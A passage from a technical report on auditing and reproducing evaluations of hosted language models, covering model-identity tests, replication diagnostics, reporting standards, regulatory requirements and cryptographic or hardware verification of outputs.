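Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, also compare categories, but use simple questions that have nothing to do with the evaluation. They ask a model to pick from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have different favourites, so the frequencies help to identify them. For each of five questions, the test compares 50 new answers with 1,000 stored ones by a chi-squared test. It then combines the five p-values:

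T = average of tan[π(½ − p_j)]

p = ½ − arctan(T) / π

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to T, while a very small one adds a lot. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005, which is still small despite the four uninformative questions.

The benchmark covered 16 models, including current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models in the cost analysis, the test decided correctly more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests per audit. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the 5,000 stored answers cost at most $0.96. Evaluators should collect such a reference set during the original run, because they can't do so after the model is gone.

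A positive result doesn't identify the cause, because Miao and colleagues found that changed settings can trigger the test even when the model is the same. A negative result doesn't rule out a change in behaviour, since a model's favourite numbers could stay the same while a new filter blocks requests about weapons. A dishonest reseller might also recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model.

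### Diagnosing a failed replication

When a repeat run falls outside its margin, it makes sense to check the cheap explanations first.

1. **Compare the digests** of the prompts, settings, grader and analysis code with those in the original manifest. A mismatch has to be resolved before anything else, because the two runs may not have asked the same questions.
2. **Re-grade the stored outputs.** If the published grader no longer gives the published categories, at least part of the difference comes from the grader. Recomputing the percentages also catches mistakes in the original analysis.
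3. **Rerun a fixed set of control prompts** whose outputs the original evaluator saved. The positive controls from the original run can serve here, along with some neutral questions.
4. **Test whether the old and new outputs come from one distribution**, separately for the control prompts and the evaluation prompts.
5. **Repeat the evaluation on an open-weight model.** This is most informative if the original evaluator ran the same model file. If its rate is unchanged, the prompts, software and grader are probably working as before, and the difference lies with the hosted model.
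6. **Judge the original claim** only after these checks.

The fourth step can come out in four ways:

| Control prompts | Evaluation prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The difference arose in the grading or analysis, or by chance |
| Changed | Changed | The model or the system around it has changed |
| Same | Changed | The provider changed how such requests are handled, or the original outputs were a favourable selection |
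| Changed | Same | The model has changed, but not noticeably on this task |

In the second row, the new run shows that the finding doesn't hold for the model now available under that name, but not whether the original figure was right. To say that the original claim was wrong, an evaluator needs evidence about the original model, such as stored outputs that don't support the published figure or a repeat run on an endpoint that appears unchanged. That endpoint could still be different, because a test with 77% power can easily miss a change.

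A test can also be too sensitive. The method with nearly tied tokens can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no measurable effect on refusals. If evaluators dismissed every failed replication because such a test had found a change, no claim about a hosted model could ever be refuted. They should therefore decide in advance which tests to run and how large a change on the control prompts would excuse a failed replication.

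### Open-weight models as a remedy

An evaluator can download an open-weight model, record the digest of its files and run the same model years later. No provider can retire that copy or add hidden instructions to it. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling recommend open-weight models for this reason, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want to make them central to social-science research with language models.

The benefit depends on running the archived file. Renting the same model from a hosting company gives much less protection, as the 34 suspected changes at such companies suggest. Evaluators who can't afford the hardware for a large model could rent a general-purpose server and load their archived copy onto it.

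The larger difficulty is that a finding about an open-weight model may not hold for the hosted model that people use. In the 2024 replication, repeating the question helped both Llama 3 models but had no significant effect on the four hosted models, including GPT-4o. Someone who had tested only one of these models would have confirmed or rejected the technique depending on which one they chose.

The value of replicating an evaluation on an open-weight model depends on the claim being tested. An archived open-weight model is a fair test of whether a technique works on language models in general, and several models are a better test. But no other model can confirm or refute a claim that a particular hosted model refused 62% of a set of requests in March. An open-weight model is still worth including in the original run, because rerunning it later can show whether the rest of the procedure has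 stayed the same.

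## Reporting the result and letting an outsider audit it

An outsider can investigate a surprising result only with the material that the original evaluator kept and shared. How much they need depends on which checks they want to make.

### Three checks on a published release

In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) tested whether repeating an instruction in a prompt makes language models follow it more closely. The main run used 300 medical questions, seven models and eight arrangements of the instruction, for a total of 16,800 planned outputs. Lavrenko released the outputs with their digests and the scoring code, and distinguished three ways to check them.

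The least demanding audit is "frozen-output verification", in which the auditor recomputes the digests of the stored files, counts the rows and recalculates the published figures. The auditor needs the files, the analysis code and a copy of the digests that the evaluator can't edit, but no access to any model. Some checks need only the paper. For example, Lavrenko reports 16,646 completed outputs, 152 truncated ones and 2 failed calls, which add up to 16,800, and the truncations listed for the eight arrangements add up to 152.

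If this check passes, the files are the ones the evaluator hashed, and the figures follow from them. The check would catch lost rows, arithmetic errors and later tampering, but not invented data, because someone could write 1,000 outputs by hand, label them, hash the files and pass.

Lavrenko calls re-grading "deterministic rejudging." It requires the release to also include the full text of the outputs and everything that defines the grader. Lavrenko's graders are programs, so every verdict should match the original. If the grader is a language model, the evaluator has to state in advance how many verdicts may change.

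Matching verdicts show that the categories came from the stated rule and that nobody relabelled awkward outputs by hand. But the evaluator may have picked the rule after seeing the outputs. Lavrenko refined the scoring after freezing the outputs, dropping one stricter test. Lavrenko discloses this and calls the analysis exploratory, but an evaluator who hadn't disclosed such changes would pass the same check.

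The rule may also reward differences that readers can't see. Lavrenko took 30 pairs in which the scoring program failed the response to a single instruction and passed the response to a repeated one, and judged them without knowing which was which. Lavrenko found the passing response better in 10 pairs and the two equally good in the other 20. The target, set beforehand, was agreement with the program in 28 pairs.

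Regeneration is the most expensive check, requiring the frozen prompts, the settings, access to the model and a budget. It is also the best protection against fabrication, because invented outputs would have to match the rates the model produces. In an example from Lavrenko's release, an earlier study had used a program to edit models' written reasoning, and 83.5% of the resulting answers about a type of sudden hearing loss contained the word "steroid". A later run on 1,000 cases gave 84.2%. The original notebook for this later part of the work had not kept the individual cases, so Lavrenko checked its figures against another run that saved all 4,000 responses.

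Regeneration has two weaknesses. If the model is hosted, a failure is ambiguous because the provider may have changed something. And an auditor can't tell from a pass how the evaluator chose the prompts. Suppose the evaluator in our invented example first wrote 220 requests, then dropped 20 that the model always answered. The refusal rate was 56% on the full set (620 of 1,100 outputs) but 62% on the published 200, and every honest rerun of those 200 will confirm the 62%.

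If W is 0.06, publishing only the lowest of 20 complete runs would lower the rate by just about 1.4 points on average. Auditors of a large evaluation should therefore worry more about discarded prompts than about discarded runs.

### When only the arithmetic is open

In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested a model, GLM-5.2, on 60 cases based on consumer complaints, each with one clean and three damaged versions of the evidence. For each version, the model made a decision, audited it and then handled any escalation, for a total of 720 calls. Rahman released the code, counts, tables and other derived data but withheld the raw prompts and responses, and states that the release doesn't allow anyone to replay the original calls.

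The table of results accounts for all 713 rows Rahman kept, and the outputs in the required format add up to the stated 470. An auditor can also recompute the bootstrap intervals, because they use a published seed.

However, an outsider cannot explain the most striking result by recalculating it. All 85 correctly formatted outputs counted as successes when the evidence was clean, and none of the 385 did when it was damaged. To count as a success, an output had to be in the right format and contain a positive verdict that the model itself wrote in one of the fields. This split could mean that the model recognized damaged evidence every time, but it could also mean that the prompts revealed which version the model was reading, or that the instructions allowed no other answer. Rahman acknowledges that the prompt or the output format may have influenced the verdicts. Reading a few prompts might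 settle the question in minutes.

### Reporting standards and how far researchers follow them

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, propose a one-page form for systems that use a language model in several stages. It has ten fields:

- the type of system
- the base model, with its version and decoding settings
- the generation prompts
- the evaluation prompts or criteria
- the grader's model, version and decision procedure
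- the retrieval set-up
- the tools
- the logs of intermediate steps
- the metrics and scoring procedure
- the randomness controls, meaning seeds, sampling strategy and number of runs

A survey of what researchers already report checked 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 for eight kinds of material. Randomness controls were missing from 75% of the papers and logs of intermediate steps from 61%. Only 10% supplied six or more of the eight, while 35% supplied at most two. Unpublished generation prompts were the most common main obstacle to repeating an evaluation.

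Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct the set-ups of 20 papers and report success with two. By their definition, the number should be zero. They counted a reconstruction as successful only if the paper fully specified every essential component, but their table shows that none of the 20 fully specified its model, decoding settings or generation prompt. They also ignored code repositories, which makes the papers look worse than they are. The counts of missing items in the 55 papers are better evidence.

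The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, by 22 researchers, go further than a form. They separate requirements from recommendations for seven types of study, and often specify whether an item belongs in the paper or its supplementary material. Besides versions, settings and prompts, they cover session logs, validation against human judgment, and using an open model as a baseline. The current version dates from June 2026, so it is too early to know how many researchers follow it. The guidelines cite a review of 72 earlier papers on security and software engineering, from 2023 and 2024, which found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls.

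For dangerous capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out 28 criteria in six categories for how developers should describe chemical and biological evaluations in the reports they publish with new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three such reports with the standard. All three predate the standard, so the comparison can't show whether developers have adopted it, but it provides a baseline for measuring adoption.

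Official guidance is voluntary and mostly concerns what models can do, not what they tend to do. NIST's draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The document tells evaluators to apply the same criteria and graders to all the outputs they compare, to validate automated graders against people on a representative sample, and to record any changes to a protocol, the reasons for them and their effects. It explicitly leaves out refusal testing and any evaluation of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An evaluator measuring a refusal rate can use most of this advice, but has to adapt it without official help.

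### What the law asks for

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission explains that the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), concerns only the small number of providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These providers' model evaluations must be reproducible, which the chapter defines as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same inputs, techniques, code and conditions. Because the definition refers to "consistent" results, it leaves room for replication by category of behaviour.

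A company can show that an evaluation is reproducible by having an independent party successfully reproduce it, or by other means, such as securely giving the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation. So a company can sometimes satisfy the definition without anyone repeating the evaluation.

Signatories also have to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what the test looks like but too few to check the grading. If a grader had mislabelled 10% of the outputs, five random samples would all be correctly labelled 59% of the time. An auditor would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mislabelled output.

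Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The provider may have retired the model version a company evaluated by the time of an audit, so companies need to save the model's outputs now.

### A minimum report

A category-level result needs some items that the ReproEvalCard form has no field for, including the manifest digest and the criterion for a successful replication. The eight entries below are enough for most purposes. They are filled in for the invented evaluation, with invented dates and details.

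| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Snapshot of 10 February 2026, through the developer's own service, 2 to 6 March 2026, temperature 1 |
| Manifest digest | All 64 digits, with a third party's timestamp from 1 March |
| Codebook | Version 1.2, with four categories; its digest is in the manifest |
| Number of samples | 200 requests with five outputs each, one per day |
| Counts | Refuse 620, partly comply 140, comply 240, no answer 0; a separate file gives the counts for every request |
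| Grader agreement | The grader matched human labels on 186 of 200 randomly chosen outputs (κ = 0.87) |
| Exclusions | None; the program resent 12 calls after server errors |
| Replication criterion | Same requests, same number of outputs, same grader: the 90% interval for the change in refusal rate lies within ±5 points. Re-grading may change at most 10 of the 1,000 categories |

The file of counts per request deserves its place, because the totals alone can't show whether the model is consistent. For refusals, the file reduces to this:

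| Refusals out of five outputs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 53 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 97 |

The model refused either every time or never on 150 of the requests, and refused in some runs but not others on 50. A reader can use the six counts to calculate that W is 0.06 and B is 0.1756, and then work out how much the rate should vary in a rerun. The counts contain no text, so an evaluator can usually publish them even when the prompts and outputs have to stay private.

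### An outsider's audit of the example

Suppose an auditor checks this report in October 2026. They download the release, recompute every digest and check the manifest's digest against the timestamp. Everything matches. Counting the stored categories gives 620, 140 and 240, and the table of refusals also adds up to 620 (12 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 11 × 3 + 18 × 4 + 97 × 5).

The call log has 1,012 entries, which fits 1,000 outputs and 12 resent calls. But the evaluator wrote that log and could have deleted lines, so the auditor asks for the provider's usage record for the account. If the provider had charged for 3,000 calls, the evaluator would have to explain the other 1,988.

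Next, the auditor re-grades the outputs. The grader is an open-weight model, so the auditor can run the archived file themselves. It assigns the published category to 996 outputs and a different one to four, which is within the limit of ten differences.

The auditor also recalculates the grader's agreement with the human labels. The human labellers put 123 of the 200 outputs under "refuse", 28 under "partly comply" and 49 under "comply", while the grader put 124, 28 and 48. Chance agreement is therefore 46%, and the reported kappa of 0.87 is correct. The full table of verdicts also shows a detail missing from the summary, which is that the human labellers agreed with only 21 of the grader's 28 "partly comply" verdicts.

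To check whether this was chance, the auditor has two new people label 30 outputs from each category without seeing the grader's verdicts. They agree with the grader on 29 of the refusals and 28 of the full answers but only 22 of the partial ones, so the grader's weakness on partial answers is real. The published rate of 14% for partial compliance may still be about right, since the people and the grader put the same number of outputs in that category, but the label on any single partial answer is unreliable.

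Finally, the auditor reruns the evaluation over five days. The control prompts show no sign that the model has changed. The new outputs include 600 refusals, which puts the refusal rate 2 percentage points lower than before, with a 90% interval for the drop of 0.2 to 3.8 points. The whole interval lies within the five-point margin, so the refusal rate has replicated.

The auditor can't rule out from any of this that the evaluator discarded inconvenient requests before 1 March. They can ask for the pilot data and the earlier drafts, but the evaluator can withhold those. The original report would have been stronger if the evaluator had used a public random number to select the 200 requests from a larger frozen set.

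### Materials that can't be public

An audit like this needs the prompts and outputs, and there are good reasons not to publish them.

Publishing the prompts may spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them. Some evaluators add a canary string to their files. This unique marker lets developers filter the files out of their training data, but only if they look for it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private.

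A compromise is to publish some requests in full and only salted digests of the rest. If a future model behaves very differently on the two groups, it may have been trained on the published requests. This check is weak when the set is small. With 50 published requests, 150 withheld ones and five outputs for each, the difference between the two refusal rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so only a gap of about 14 points or more would be distinguishable from noise.

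Sealed items also need a custodian to run the tests. NIST has started a programme that tests models, initially vision-language models, on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. But sealing the items means fewer people can find faults in them. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by studying individual problems, which outsiders can't do with a sealed test.

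In an evaluation of requests about biological weapons, an auditor most needs to read the outputs labelled "comply", but those are also the most dangerous to publish. The evaluator can publish the counts, the digests and perhaps the refusals, and let a few approved auditors read the rest on a secure system. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that some developers already share details of their evaluations privately with government institutes, and argues that wider publication would let more experts suggest improvements to the methods.

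If auditors can read only a sample, they should choose it themselves, at random, after the evaluator has published digests of all the outputs. Otherwise the evaluator could alter the selected outputs before showing them. If 5% of all the outputs are faulty, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output.

Evaluators should redact personal data, but doing so changes the digest. They can publish the digests of both versions and let a trusted auditor confirm that only names and other identifying details were removed. Re-grading the redacted version is also worthwhile, because the grader may have relied on a removed detail. The software-engineering guidelines recommend disclosing prompts broadly, with exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. An evaluator who uses one of these exceptions should state which of the three checks it makes impossible.

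### Which model produced the outputs

Even complete and unaltered files may come from a different model than the one the report names. An evaluator could make a competitor look dangerous by substituting outputs from a less cautious model, and a developer could make its own model look safer by using outputs from a more cautious one.

The simplest evidence for a hosted model is the provider's own record. For each of the 320 requests in the study that randomly assigned formats to written theories, Panossian sent the request, then separately retrieved the completed response and the provider's record of what it had received. An outsider has to trust the account holder unless they are allowed to retrieve the records themselves before the provider deletes them. A provider could remove the need for that trust by digitally signing each response together with the prompt, the time and the model's name.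 A signature takes almost no computation to make or check, but it only proves what the provider claimed, so it wouldn't reveal that the provider had quietly substituted a cheaper model.

With an open-weight model, the auditor can test the outputs directly. If the evaluator used a deterministic server and published the seeds, the auditor can rerun a random sample and compare the outputs byte for byte. If not, the auditor can run each prompt and its published output through the model and compute the probability of every output token. Text from another model will usually contain more tokens to which the named model assigns low probability, though text from a slightly modified version of the named model could still pass. This check is faster than regenerating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once, and small rounding differences hardly affect the result.

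Trusted hardware could give similar assurance for a closed model. The processor contains a secret signing key from its manufacturer. It hashes the software and model files as they load, runs them in memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and issues a signed statement of the hashes, which the software can tie to a particular prompt and output. Outsiders could then compare the hashes from March and October without seeing the model, which would settle most arguments about whether it had changed.

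The model runs in much the usual way on such hardware, so the extra computation is modest compared with a cryptographic proof. The provider also has to run its service this way and connect the digest to a public model name, which is the harder part. Auditors have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way to extract the key.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. For each output, it then computes a proof that the committed parameters produce the reported token scores for the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning the parameters. To cover sampled text, the proof must also include the random numbers, and the provider must have committed to the seed beforehand. Otherwise, it could try different seeds until it got an output it liked.

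Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the provider usually has to prove a rounded version of the model, which may choose a different token when two are nearly tied. As an illustration, if each proof took ten minutes on one machine, proving all 1,000 outputs would take about a week. If the provider has already committed to the outputs, the auditor can demand proofs for 59 chosen at random. Those would take about ten hours and would probably expose a provider that had substituted 5% of the 1,000 outputs.

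Hardware and cryptography, like digests, can't rule out that a provider generated 5,000 genuine outputs and published only the 1,000 that look best. To prevent this, the evaluator has to fix the number of outputs and each output's seed before the run, so that an outsider can tell if any are missing.
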